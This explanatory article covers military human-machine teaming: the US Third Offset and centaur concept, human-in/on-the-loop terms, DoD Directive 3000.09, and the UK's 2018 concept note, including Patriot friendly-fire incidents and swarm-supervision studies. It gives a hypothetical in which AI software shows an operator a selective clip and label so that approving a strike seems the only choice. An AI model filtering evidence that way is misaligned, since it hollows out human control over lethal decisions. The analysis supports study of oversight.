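# Human-machine teaming concepts adopted by the UK and NATO allies

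## Human-machine teaming and the American "centaur" idea

Human-machine teaming is the military idea of dividing tasks between people and machines so that the combination does better than either should alone. For example, a computer can follow hundreds of radar tracks at once without tiring, while a person can notice that one of them looks like an airliner in trouble. Such pairings are old, but the phrase became a theme of defence policy only in 2014 and 2015, when the United States put it at the centre of a plan to regain its military lead. NATO as an organisation, and allies such as Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, have been working out what to do with the idea since. It reached them from Washington as a strategy and an image from chess, with an older weapons policy behind both.

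### The Third Offset

The Pentagon announced this strategy, the Third Offset, in late 2014. In Pentagon usage, to offset is to make up for an opponent's strength in one area, usually numbers, with a lead in another. In the 1950s that lead was in nuclear weapons, and from the 1970s it was in guided weapons and stealth aircraft. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, believed that the United States was losing its lead in guided weapons. He told a forum that Russia and China had caught up with the United States in areas from sensor networks to logistics (USNI News, 2016). According to Pellerin (2015), two studies fed into the strategy. One was about how to fight a great power that has just as many guided weapons and the advantage of fighting near home. The other, by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, was about autonomy.

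In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work described the answer as a hypothesis that advances in artificial intelligence and autonomy would open a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". That description fits the think tank Brookings's observation that planners had known where the first two offsets would end, but not where the third would.

Work set out five building blocks in a speech of December 2015, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015):

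- Learning machines: software that sorts through very large amounts of data and finds patterns in it.
- Human-machine collaboration: computers that help a person reach a better decision in time for it to matter.
- Assisted human operations: equipment such as exoskeletons and wearable electronics that helps a soldier do the job.
- Human-machine combat teaming: crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together.
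- Better autonomous weapons: munitions that share data over a network and can do more without an operator.

Human-machine collaboration and combat teaming are teaming in the strict sense. But the more an autonomous missile can do by itself, the less it needs a human partner. An ally could adopt the teaming concepts without saying anything about autonomous weapons.

Much of the appeal was speed. Work told Joint Force Quarterly (2017), a US military journal, that connecting machines through common data standards would let human operators decide sooner and achieve battlefield effects faster. This argument supports keeping a person in the team only if that person does not slow it down.

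Work presented the strategy to allies early. On 10 September 2015, during Britain's defence review, he told an audience at the Royal United Services Institute in London that it would rest on collaboration and combat teaming, as Defense News (2015) reported.

The label fell out of use after Work left office, and American attention has since moved towards quantity. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027 and that its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The mission wording that Vincent quotes does not mention people and machines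 as partners. One mission statement is thin evidence that the Pentagon has lost interest in teaming, but the emphasis clearly differs from that of 2015.

### The centaur and its two claims

Work used the centaur image two months after the London speech, when he told a story about chess at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California (Freedberg, 2015). In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and everybody thought that was important. Work thought a 2005 tournament was more important, because two amateurs with three personal computers won its $20,000 prize against a field that included supercomputers. Chess players call a team of humans and computers a centaur, after the creature of Greek myth that is half human and half horse. Britain's 2018 concept note used the same chess story.

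Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the centaur idea most fully for military use. He had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a press note on Work's speech, Scharre (2015) defined "centaur warfighting" as using the distinct advantages of people and machines together. His 2016 law journal article, "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation", starts from the premise that automated systems are brittle. They do exactly what they were programmed to do, even when circumstances have changed and any person would see that the instruction no longer makes sense. Scharre's example, quoted in Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*, is an alarm clock set for the wrong half of the day. Scharre proposes that the machine supply speed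 and precision while a human oversees it, steps in when it fails and carries the moral responsibility.

The centaur image makes it easy to confuse two claims. The first is that mixed teams beat people alone and machines alone. The second is that the person stays in charge of the team. Both held in the 2005 tournament, because the amateurs made their computers stronger and also chose the moves.

But the performance claim is empirical, and whether it holds can change from task to task and year to year. In chess, programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little in an ordinary game. The authority claim is a decision about who should answer for the use of force. Evidence that mixed teams win does not show that a person must lead them, and a government can insist on human authority even where the human makes the team slower.

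In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) accept that people and machines will fight together, but suspect that AI will direct the humans in key areas of warfare, like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. If they are right, there is still a case for teaming, but it no longer offers the reassurance that many officials took from it.

Scharre has also grown less sure about the human's place. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the pace of war could eventually, perhaps over several decades, exceed what people can follow. One way to preserve the claim that humans keep authority is to apply it to the mission as a whole. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes people commanding the mission while machines carry out many of the tasks within it. This position is coherent, but it involves less human control than requiring a human decision behind each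 shot.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms for dividing decisions between people and machines are easiest to keep straight with a single example. Suppose a battery of interceptor missiles, with a radar, a computer and a duty officer, guards an airfield.

Air defence is a favourable case for machines, so lessons from the battery may not apply to an infantry patrol. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) contrasts the sky, where there is little clutter and sensors can tell objects apart fairly easily, with a city street, where a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace but rejects them for close combat on the ground.

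Suppose first that the battery's computer applies fixed rules. Any object that flies towards the airfield above a certain speed and does not answer an identification signal counts as hostile. This is an automated system. It responds to the same input in the same way, and its engineers can predict the response. An autonomous system has a goal, such as protecting the airfield with the interceptors that remain, and chooses which threats to engage and in what order, including in situations that nobody scripted. The boundary between the two is blurry, and engineers draw it in different places.

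The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so even a battery with simple fixed rules qualifies if it picks its targets and fires by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s and was arguably autonomous under this test. Britain long set a much higher bar for autonomy, so it could have classed the same battery as merely automated.

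The loop terms describe the officer's role in firing the battery. With a human in the loop, the computer tracks the incoming objects and recommends a response, and the battery fires only when the officer approves. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the officer switches the battery on and has no further part in choosing targets. Just Security roughly equates the first two arrangements with the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

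A hypothetical example shows why armed forces move from one arrangement to another. A cruise missile that appears on radar 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second leaves the officer a little over a minute, which is enough for one missile. If ten arrive together and the officer gives each of them ten seconds, they will hit the airfield while the officer is considering the seventh. Here a human in the loop makes the team worse at its job, so the two centaur claims are no longer both true.

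Whether the officer is in or on the loop is often a choice rather than a fact about the hardware. Just Security cites the Altius drones, which the American company Anduril markets with an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to approve each engagement. The loop terms also omit which tasks a human controls and when the human intervenes, two questions that Giordano and Annett (2026) add in *Controlling Command*. An officer who spends an hour setting the battery's limits before a raid and then only watches may shape the outcome more than one who approves recommendations every few seconds with no time to check them.

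### Human judgment and human control

The American rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, before the Third Offset. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This is not a requirement for a human in the loop, though it is often misread as one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the policy. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons. Most proposals for them must go through a demanding review by senior officials, but some are exempt. One exemption is directly relevant to the battery because it covers operator-supervised systems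 that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attack. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, was still correcting the misreading in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

Several European governments, and campaigners for a treaty, prefer another standard, meaningful human control, which in its basic sense means that people must keep real control over the use of force. This standard and appropriate judgment could lead to different conclusions if the airfield's commander studied the battery's test results, knew that no civilian aircraft were flying, and set the battery to fire by itself until dawn with nobody watching. An American lawyer could argue that the commander used appropriate judgment when switching it on. Someone who insists on meaningful human control would probably want a person who understands what the battery is doing and can stop it during the night.

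This conclusion is only probable because neither phrase has an agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats defended the looseness of theirs by arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. A supporter of meaningful control might accept the unattended battery if the commander had limited its range and hours tightly enough. The two standards may therefore permit the same weapon in a particular case, although one starts from a decision and the other from continuing control. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects more fundamentally that the American standard is departmental policy and not law. The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in US drone strikes.

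The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which became law at the end of 2025, addresses the notification of waivers under the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive still seems to be in force.

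It is unclear how far a new version would go. One expert told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. Others want broader definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In the battery's case, the definition would then cover a program, perhaps running at a distant headquarters, that ranks the threats before the officer sees them.

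In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an accident with a hastily fielded system could cost the United States its access to foreign bases and airspace, the concern that affects allies most directly. A Senate panel approved its own rules for autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but Congress was still considering safeguards in late October (Price, 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

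### Strategies, policies, doctrine and concept notes

The Third Offset and Directive 3000.09 are different kinds of document, and the allied papers on teaming vary in the same way. The kind of document a statement comes from matters a good deal.

A political strategy states what leaders want and where they intend to put money and effort. It can change a great deal, but officers break no rule by ignoring it. The Third Offset was a strategy, and its name fell out of use soon after its author left office. NATO's papers on AI and autonomy are also strategies, but they carry more weight because the member governments agreed to them.

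A policy here means a document that binds the organisation that issues it until it is replaced. Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to named officials and cancels its 2012 predecessor. However, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. One country's policy also does not bind another's forces, even when both are defending the same airfield.

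Doctrine is guidance on how to fight with the forces that exist today. Military schools teach it, and commanders should normally follow it but may depart from it when the situation gives them good reason. For the battery, doctrine would include where to place it and how its crew should work with friendly pilots.

A concept note describes how armies, navies and air forces might fight in ten or twenty years, so that planners know what to test and what to buy. It can be bolder than a policy because nobody has to obey it. The UK's 2018 paper on human-machine teaming is a concept note, and where it differs from British policy on the human role in weapons, British forces have to follow the policy.

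## The UK's 2018 joint concept note on human-machine teaming

*Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18) is the UK Ministry of Defence's main text on teaming. The ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre wrote and issued it in May 2018 at the direction of the Chiefs of Staff. The centre wanted it to guide how the armed forces develop up to 2035 and to help frame later policy on automation and autonomy.

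The note covers remote and automated systems, the ministry's term for uncrewed vehicles and AI software, ranging from a refitted aircraft carrier to a disposable drone that fits in the palm of a hand. It considers them only in the era of narrow AI, when each program is good at particular tasks. The ministry left out artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do equally well. It said that when or if the era of general intelligence approaches, the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid". This caveat is unusually frank for a planning document, but it is hard to apply because the ministry did not explain how anyone would recognise that this era was approaching or who would announce it.

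The note's short annex on the meaning of autonomy matters mainly for British weapons policy. *Shifting definitions* (2018), published by the campaign group Article 36, welcomed the annex as a sign of flexibility. Chapter 4 contains the argument about teaming, and the earlier chapters explain why the ministry expected to have so many machines to team with people.

### Augment, parallel, supersede

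The ministry thought that these systems would probably improve exponentially but that nobody could confidently predict when, so it described three overlapping phases instead of a timetable.

In the augment phase, machines give existing units extra help. People control most of the vehicles remotely, software does single jobs such as recognising faces, and the forces adjust their structure without redesigning it. In the parallel phase, machines work alongside older equipment with equal status. Cheap drones watch more ground for longer, which produces more video than people can watch, so software has to sift it. In the supersede phase, some current equipment becomes obsolete. An uncrewed fighter might react faster than a pilot can, or a well-armoured tank might be useless because swarms of drones have destroyed the lorries that bring its fuel.

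The model for this sequence is the decline of the battleship. Between the world wars, navies spent most of their money on battleships, which almost tripled in displacement, doubled their gun range and became 50 percent faster. These changes improved what battleships could already do. Aircraft in 1914 were slow, short-ranged and lightly armed, and their main job at sea was to find targets for the big guns. Later they attacked ships themselves, and by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated naval warfare. Most advances in aircraft design came first from civilian industry, and the ministry expected the best AI to come from there too.

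This is a good argument for spending some money early on an immature technology, but it is weaker as a forecast because it rests on a single case in which the new technology succeeded. An enthusiast in 1920 could have said much the same about airships. The argument also compares two kinds of crewed machine, battleships and the aircraft that sank them, so it gives no guidance on how to divide work between people and machines.

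This is in tension with the rest of the note, because if an uncrewed fighter wins by acting faster than any human can, it is not obvious what its human partner would contribute.

### The argument for teams

The ministry begins its answer by quoting Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, on the 2005 chess tournament that Robert Work also liked to describe. Two amateurs won, although the grandmasters they beat understood chess better and other entrants had more computing power. Kasparov attributed their win to a better way of working with their computers, which they steered towards the positions that deserved a deep look. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

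The ministry concluded that military advantage is more likely to come from the most effective human-machine team than from the newest or most expensive algorithm. This conclusion is attractive to a medium-sized power, which cannot outspend the United States or China on computing but can hope to train its people better.

The note rests a lot on one chess tournament, and chess is an odd choice of example. Next in the chapter, the ministry proposes a rule of thumb that a machine will do well at a task if people can write down clear rules and measures of success for it. Few activities fit that description better than chess, so by this rule the machine should eventually have needed no help. A footnote in the note even mentions AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play at the very highest level in four hours.

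The rule of thumb does explain why accounting and insurance estimation, which people find demanding, turned out to be easier to automate than waiting on tables. The ministry used it to identify the relative strengths of computers and humans. Computers are good at searching structured data, counting, classifying, and predictable physical work such as manufacturing. They are worse at making sense of images and sounds, predicting what people will do, and handling soft or delicate objects. Humans understand context, and in a new situation they tend to produce an imperfect answer that still works, whereas a machine may fail completely.

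The Ministry of Defence expected jobs such as storming a building to be among the last to be automated. A soldier doing this has to decide in an instant whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up, and must also open doors, climb ladders and shift rubble.

The note's division between what computers do well and what they do badly is untidy in places. It lists driving as a strength but understanding a road scene as a weakness. It also lists images as a weakness, even though, according to the same paragraph, machines increasingly beat people at recognising them.

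The ministry rejects the approach of automating whatever can be automated and leaving the rest to people. It argues that such systems would be cheap but less resilient and less effective, because forces operate in changing conditions and need to adapt. Chapter 3 of the note explains that automated systems have hard limits, and when they reach one they either fail badly or pass the problem to a person who has not been paying attention. People are poor at monitoring, and they lose skills that they do not practise. The ministry's example is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. People left with the remaining tasks therefore spend hours watching and then have to handle the hardest problems.

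### Variable autonomy as mission command

The ministry's alternative is variable autonomy, the ability to change, during a mission, how much a machine does without human direction. For instance, a supply robot might drive itself across empty farmland, then switch to an operator's direct control when it enters a village.

The UK Ministry of Defence presents human-machine teaming as mission command adapted for AI. Under mission command, a commander sets the goal and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The commander accepts some risk so that subordinates can act faster and on their own initiative. With machines, the commander would make the same trade-off by adjusting the level of automation as circumstances change, but judging the risk "will remain a human responsibility".

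The analogy is limited because the machines the ministry had in mind, unlike a lieutenant, could not question an order, guess what the commander would want in an unforeseen situation, or answer for the result. So the ministry borrowed the part of mission command that gives subordinates freedom to act, but kept the judgement with people. That seems sensible, but a human must repeatedly decide how much freedom each machine should have, and those decisions also take up attention.

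The ministry also wanted to save people's attention by keeping machines in a shared pool instead of tying each one to a single operator. Whoever best understood the situation could take the machine that suited the task and release it afterwards. Permissions would differ from person to person. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room should not be able to fly a complex aircraft, but could, with permission, briefly control its camera to point out a target to the pilot. This requires open technical standards, controls that people can use without retraining, and someone to track who is using what.

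If pooling works, the forces should judge equipment differently. The ministry suggested assessing quality across the whole force instead of for each platform. For example, a mediocre drone that any platoon can use may be worth more than an excellent one that only its own operator can use.

### How many machines one person can handle

All this depends on how much one person can manage. The ministry gives several figures in a box in chapter 4, but their quality varies considerably.

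A 1988 handbook is the source for the claim that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and only two or three when the items keep changing. British Army doctrine is the source for the rule that a commander should have no more than five subordinate groups. Neither source is about machines. Remembering an item is not the same as controlling a drone, and subordinate groups have their own leaders.

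In 2016 trials by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the ministry's research agency) and the company Qinetiq, operators could handle up to four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. An operator could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took their full attention, and the other systems went unwatched "whether the operator intends to do so or not".

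This finding is plausible and best supports variable autonomy. However, the note gives no reference for the trials, no number of participants and no measure of success. Readers cannot tell whether coping meant making no mistakes or merely finishing.

The ministry also states in the box that trials have shown one person can effectively control 80 or more drones if the swarm appears to the operator as a single entity. It cites a chapter by Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, which it dates to 2004 but which was published in 2006. The abstract describes search munitions, a cross between a drone and a missile, and mentions neither a trial nor the number 80.

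Related work by some of the same researchers suggests that this evidence came from simulations. *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions* (Scerri, Liao and colleagues, 2004) describes software proxies coordinating 200 munitions as they found and destroyed ground targets in support of a crewed aircraft. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) reports initial results from a large number of drones and a small number of humans. Work on this scale in 2004 was presumably simulated, so it gives reasonable support to the idea that software can coordinate a swarm but little support to claims about what operators can do in the field.

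The number also measures something different from the four or five systems in the British trials, because an operator who sees the swarm as a single unit controls only that unit, while software controls the 80 individual systems.

Better evidence on whether one person can supervise a swarm came after the note. OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested swarms at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a commander who completed the missions in the final exercise with a swarm of 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Adams explained in an Oregon State University article that the commander picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, like a quarterback. Nobody steered the vehicles one at a time. In Popular Science's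 *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, about a test with 130 robots, a leader of Raytheon BBN's work on the programme gave a description similar to Adams's.

The single commander did not always work alone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also from OFFSET, describes a human team with five roles, including a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, and field staff who deployed and recovered the robots. The commander planned the mission but did not command the swarm directly. Some of the roles existed only because of how the experiments were run, and a real unit might not need them all, but a force that planned on one person per hundred robots would underestimate the staff it needed.

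### One operator, five drones and an emergency

A made-up example shows why the ministry cared more about varying autonomy than about finding the right number.

Suppose that one operator watches the roads around a village with five drones. Each drone needs ten seconds of attention, for a look at its video and a correction to its camera, and can then look after itself for 40 seconds. Researchers use these two quantities to estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can tend:

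fan-out = (time a robot can look after itself ÷ time it takes to attend to it) + 1

Fan-out here is 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5, so the operator can only just manage. Sycara (2016), who also worked on the search munitions chapter, described fan-out as an upper bound with many practical limits.

One of those limits is that an emergency can disrupt the operator's round. Suppose ice forms on the wing of drone three just as the operator gets to it, and the operator has to fly it by hand for two minutes. Drone four, the next in line, is overdue after ten seconds. After 40 seconds all four other drones are overdue, and for the remaining 80 seconds nobody is watching the roads properly. Removing one drone would barely help, because it would free only ten seconds in each round.

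With variable autonomy, the operator tells the other four drones to hold their orbits while software searches the video for vehicles. If each drone can now operate unattended for five minutes, the operator has ample time to handle the emergency.

But suppose that a minute later the software flags a pickup truck heading for the village. It may be carrying fighters or a family. The ministry wants people to answer ambiguous questions like this, but the only person available is busy keeping drone three from hitting a hillside. If the drone is cheap, the operator can let it crash and assess the truck. Otherwise, someone else from the shared pool has to assess it.

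The operator's ability to cope depends on how often emergencies coincide. If each drone causes one two-minute emergency an hour, five drones take up ten minutes of the operator's hour. A swarm of 80 with the same failure rate would produce 160 minutes of emergencies every hour, when one person has only 60. The operator must let software deal with most of them or accept the losses, which may be fine for cheap scouts but is harder to accept for armed drones.

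Handing drones to a colleague has drawbacks too. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of simulated swarms and asked them the colour of the one drone that disappeared in each clip. Small changes in swarm size between clips made little difference to accuracy, but when a swarm grew by eight drones at once, accuracy was lower than for swarms that had stayed the same size. After a small decrease, volunteers tended to report at least as high a workload as when the swarm had been that size all along, as if some of the earlier effort lingered.

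The volunteers came from an online panel and only watched, so the results may not apply to trained crews who have to make decisions. The results do suggest that an operator who suddenly takes over several drones will not work as well as one who has had them from the start. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to define a universal manageable swarm size, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. The ministry's figure of four or five is best read as a result for one kind of task.

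### What happened with Patriot

The ministry relied on American experience with Patriot, an air defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles by itself, for evidence of the danger of getting the human role wrong. Its source was *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system, on and off, for more than 35 years. Paul Scharre's preface tied the study to the US Third Offset strategy, so the ministry was drawing on an American warning about American strategy. Chapter 4 refers only to lessons from incidents in US air defence and does not mention that one of the aircraft involved was British.

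Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident and began to trust the mode too much. Hawley set out the risks in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

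During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, which the system classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew engaged it. Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before anything fired. Later, the radar falsely detected a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead, and the interceptor shot it down.

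Hawley's account strongly supports the ministry's criticism of all-or-nothing automation. His main complaint about the automatic mode is that it gave operators few chances to influence what the system did.

In the F-18 case, standby was an improvised form of variable autonomy, since it let commanders reduce the system's autonomy and then restore it. The officer who restored it did not know, or had forgotten, what else was switched on. A force that constantly varies autonomy will create many more opportunities for this mistake. The ministry asked for simple controls and for alerts that reach people in time to act, but it did not discuss the danger of operators losing track of a machine's mode.

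Hawley is also much less hopeful than the ministry about the remedy. Hawley thinks people are very poor at supervising highly automated systems and cannot reasonably be expected to do it reliably. A crew without enough training leaves the system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules are, and Hawley no longer knows how much training would be enough. The Army revised its training after 2003 but did not lengthen it much, and similar errors occurred in later tests. Hawley does not oppose automation, which a battery needs against a mass of incoming missiles, but advises using it prudently, with crews who expect the system to be wrong sometimes and have practised on difficult cases. The ministry's call for realistic training and repeated experiments fits that advice.

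Ding (2024) interprets the same accidents differently. After examining four cases, including the 2003 shootdowns, Ding finds that the decisive choices came earlier, when procurement officials and contractors developed the software. Ding does not deny that operators made errors. But if Ding is right, better teamwork at the console comes too late to fix the main problem, and a military that wants good teams must involve users while the software can still be changed. Hawley similarly complains that American procurement leaves most serious testing until it is too late to redesign anything.

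### Trust, and decisions that only look human

The ministry expected trust to limit automation as much as technology does. It listed four sources of trust in a machine. People trust a machine more if they understand how it works, can predict what it will do and have often seen it work well. Their trust also depends on context, just as a driver relies less on a car on an icy road. Trust matters more as the number of machines per person rises. Citing a 2003 conference paper by Dixon and Wickens, the ministry noted that unreliable automation erodes trust and that operators who distrust their machines have more work to do.

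These four factors explain why people trust a machine, but not whether that trust is justified. Patriot crews were very familiar with their system, and its years of apparently good performance contributed to their excessive trust in it. Understanding and prediction are also the hardest of the four to obtain with modern AI, as the ministry partly acknowledged when it described many advanced techniques as opaque and unpredictable. A commander needs trust that matches the machine's reliability in the situation at hand, which will sometimes mean less trust than the crew feels.

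In one sentence, the joint concept note warns that AI might filter information so that only one rational choice is left, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision". For example, the operator of the five drones might see a ten-second clip of the pickup truck, a label that reads "armed group, 94 percent" and a button for approving a strike. The operator would be in the loop, and every rule that requires human approval would be satisfied. But if the software chose the clip and the label, and left out the 20 minutes in which the same truck delivered bread, approval would seem like the only sensible response.

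The warning undermines much of what officials say about human authority over machines, and the ministry did not develop it. The ministry called for standards, testing and "meaningful human accountability". Accountability is a weaker demand than control, because an operator can be held accountable for a strike without having had any real chance to prevent it. A better safeguard would let the operator see the raw video, or would require the software to show the best evidence against its own label, though both take time, which the ministry also wanted to save.

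### What Britain took from the American version

The concept note clearly draws on American thinking. A quotation from Scharre appears on its own page before the preface. The note takes the idea of the "combat cloud", the network through which people would share machines and information, from David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, and its battleship comparison draws on the American analyst T. X. Hammes.

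The ministry told the chess story without using the word "centaur". It gave no reason, and the omission may mean nothing. But Kasparov's emphasis on process suits the note better than the image of a centaur, which joins one human permanently to one machine. The British team is a changing group of people who borrow machines from one another.

The ministry also played down the American origin of the idea. Footnote 35 describes the Third Offset as the version best known to British military audiences, and adds that its core elements mirror earlier Russian and Chinese programmes, but gives no source for the dates. If the claim is right, teaming is a general trend that Britain would have to respond to regardless of what Washington did. That position was convenient for an ally, especially once the Third Offset label had begun to fade.

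The note develops three of Work's five building blocks, those about learning machines, collaboration and combat teaming, and contains little about equipment that soldiers wear. It repeats the ministry's position that Britain does not operate autonomous weapons and does not plan to develop them. But it also suggests that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do, in which case a state might struggle to justify not using them.

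The British concerns are those of a smaller country. Robert Work wanted to restore an American lead over Russia and China. The ministry worried about a shortage of skilled people, about buying foreign equipment containing AI that nobody in Britain could check, and about cheap technology that gives minor opponents disproportionate power. As one example, the note cites an American ally that fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter.

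The note's lexicon defines artificial intelligence and information advantage but, oddly, not a human-machine team. The closest the text comes to a definition is describing a team as the "effective integration" of people, AI and robotics into systems that outperform an opponent. If only effective combinations count as teams, no trial could show that a team is ineffective. A usable definition would include teams that perform badly, so that the forces could compare teams with people alone and machines alone.

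### The trouble with lists of strengths

Psychologists had been arguing about lists like the ministry's for decades. In 1951, Paul Fitts and colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Designers have used versions of the list ever since to divide work between the two. In a 2002 article, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that this is a mistake because it wrongly assumes that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. Automation changes that work and creates new human weaknesses while making use of the machine's strengths. They thought designers should ask how people and machines can work well together.

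The five drones illustrate the objection. On the ministry's list, searching hours of video for vehicles is a machine strength and judging whether a particular truck is suspicious is a human one, so the software searches and the operator judges. But the operator's judgement depends on searching, because an operator learns what is normal on those roads by watching them, including the dull hours when nothing happens. After a month of seeing only what the software flags, the operator no longer knows that a bread delivery comes every morning.

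Hawley similarly traces many of the difficulties with automated systems to the functions left to the operator, which almost all such systems have. Hawley calls the result a "dangerous middle ground", in which the machine is not reliable enough to be left alone and the person is too detached to step in well.

This criticism only partly applies to the ministry. It rejected the crude version of the method, knew that skills fade without use, and wanted systems that keep operators busy with searching and exploring because people concentrate better on those tasks. But it also told the forces that adaptability depends on knowing what humans and machines are each best at, which is Fitts's approach again. The lists in chapter 4 are inconsistent with the warnings in chapter 3, and the note would have been stronger if the ministry had used the warnings to decide how to apply the lists.

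Researchers on teaming still partly accept the idea that humans and machines have different strengths. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, starts from the premise that automated planners are faster than people at finding routes and sharing out tasks, but can be brittle when something unexpected happens, and that an operator's experience can then help. A list of such strengths can usefully describe one system at one time, but human planners go wrong when they treat it as a fact about humans and machines in general.

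Much of the machine half of the ministry's list quickly became outdated. The general-purpose AI models of late 2026 interpret photographs and recordings, follow loosely worded instructions and work on problems they were not prepared for, all of which were supposed to be weak points in 2018. The rule of thumb about writing down clear rules failed because a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to write the rules down. Other entries have proved more accurate. Robots are still much worse than soldiers at getting through a cluttered building. The strongest models also run in data centres, which a small drone cannot connect to when its radio link is jammed, so a machine on the battlefield may be far less capable than the best AI of its day.

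The ministry defined narrow AI as software optimised for specific tasks, which needs modification before it can do others. A single model that writes software, reads maps and summarises intelligence reports without modification is not narrow in that sense, though it cannot yet do everything a human brain can. The note's expiry clause applies when general AI approaches, and in 2026 it is hard to deny that it is approaching. On a plain reading, the forces should recheck the note's assumptions about machines before relying on them further.

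The note's assumptions about people have held up better. Human attention is still limited, monitoring is still dull, and a crew that rarely takes control will still do it badly when it has to. The principle that people should be responsible for risk also still holds, because it is not a prediction about what machines can do, but the reason for it has changed. In 2018 the ministry could say that people should judge context because they were better at it than machines. Where that stops being true, it will have to defend human judgement on other grounds, such as law or accountability.

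In May 2024, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre released *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), the fourth of five short papers leading up to a new joint concept note on command and control. The question in its subtitle is how human-machine teamed decision-makers make decisions. The 2018 note had raised this question with its remark about illusory human decisions but did not pursue it.

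## How the UK defines autonomous weapons and what human involvement it requires

In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence promised not to have autonomous weapons, but its definition of them was so demanding that no existing machine met it. Since 2022 it has focused less on what counts as autonomous and more on what people must do. This is a better approach, though the ministry has left itself a lot of room to decide what human involvement to require.

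### A definition that no weapon met

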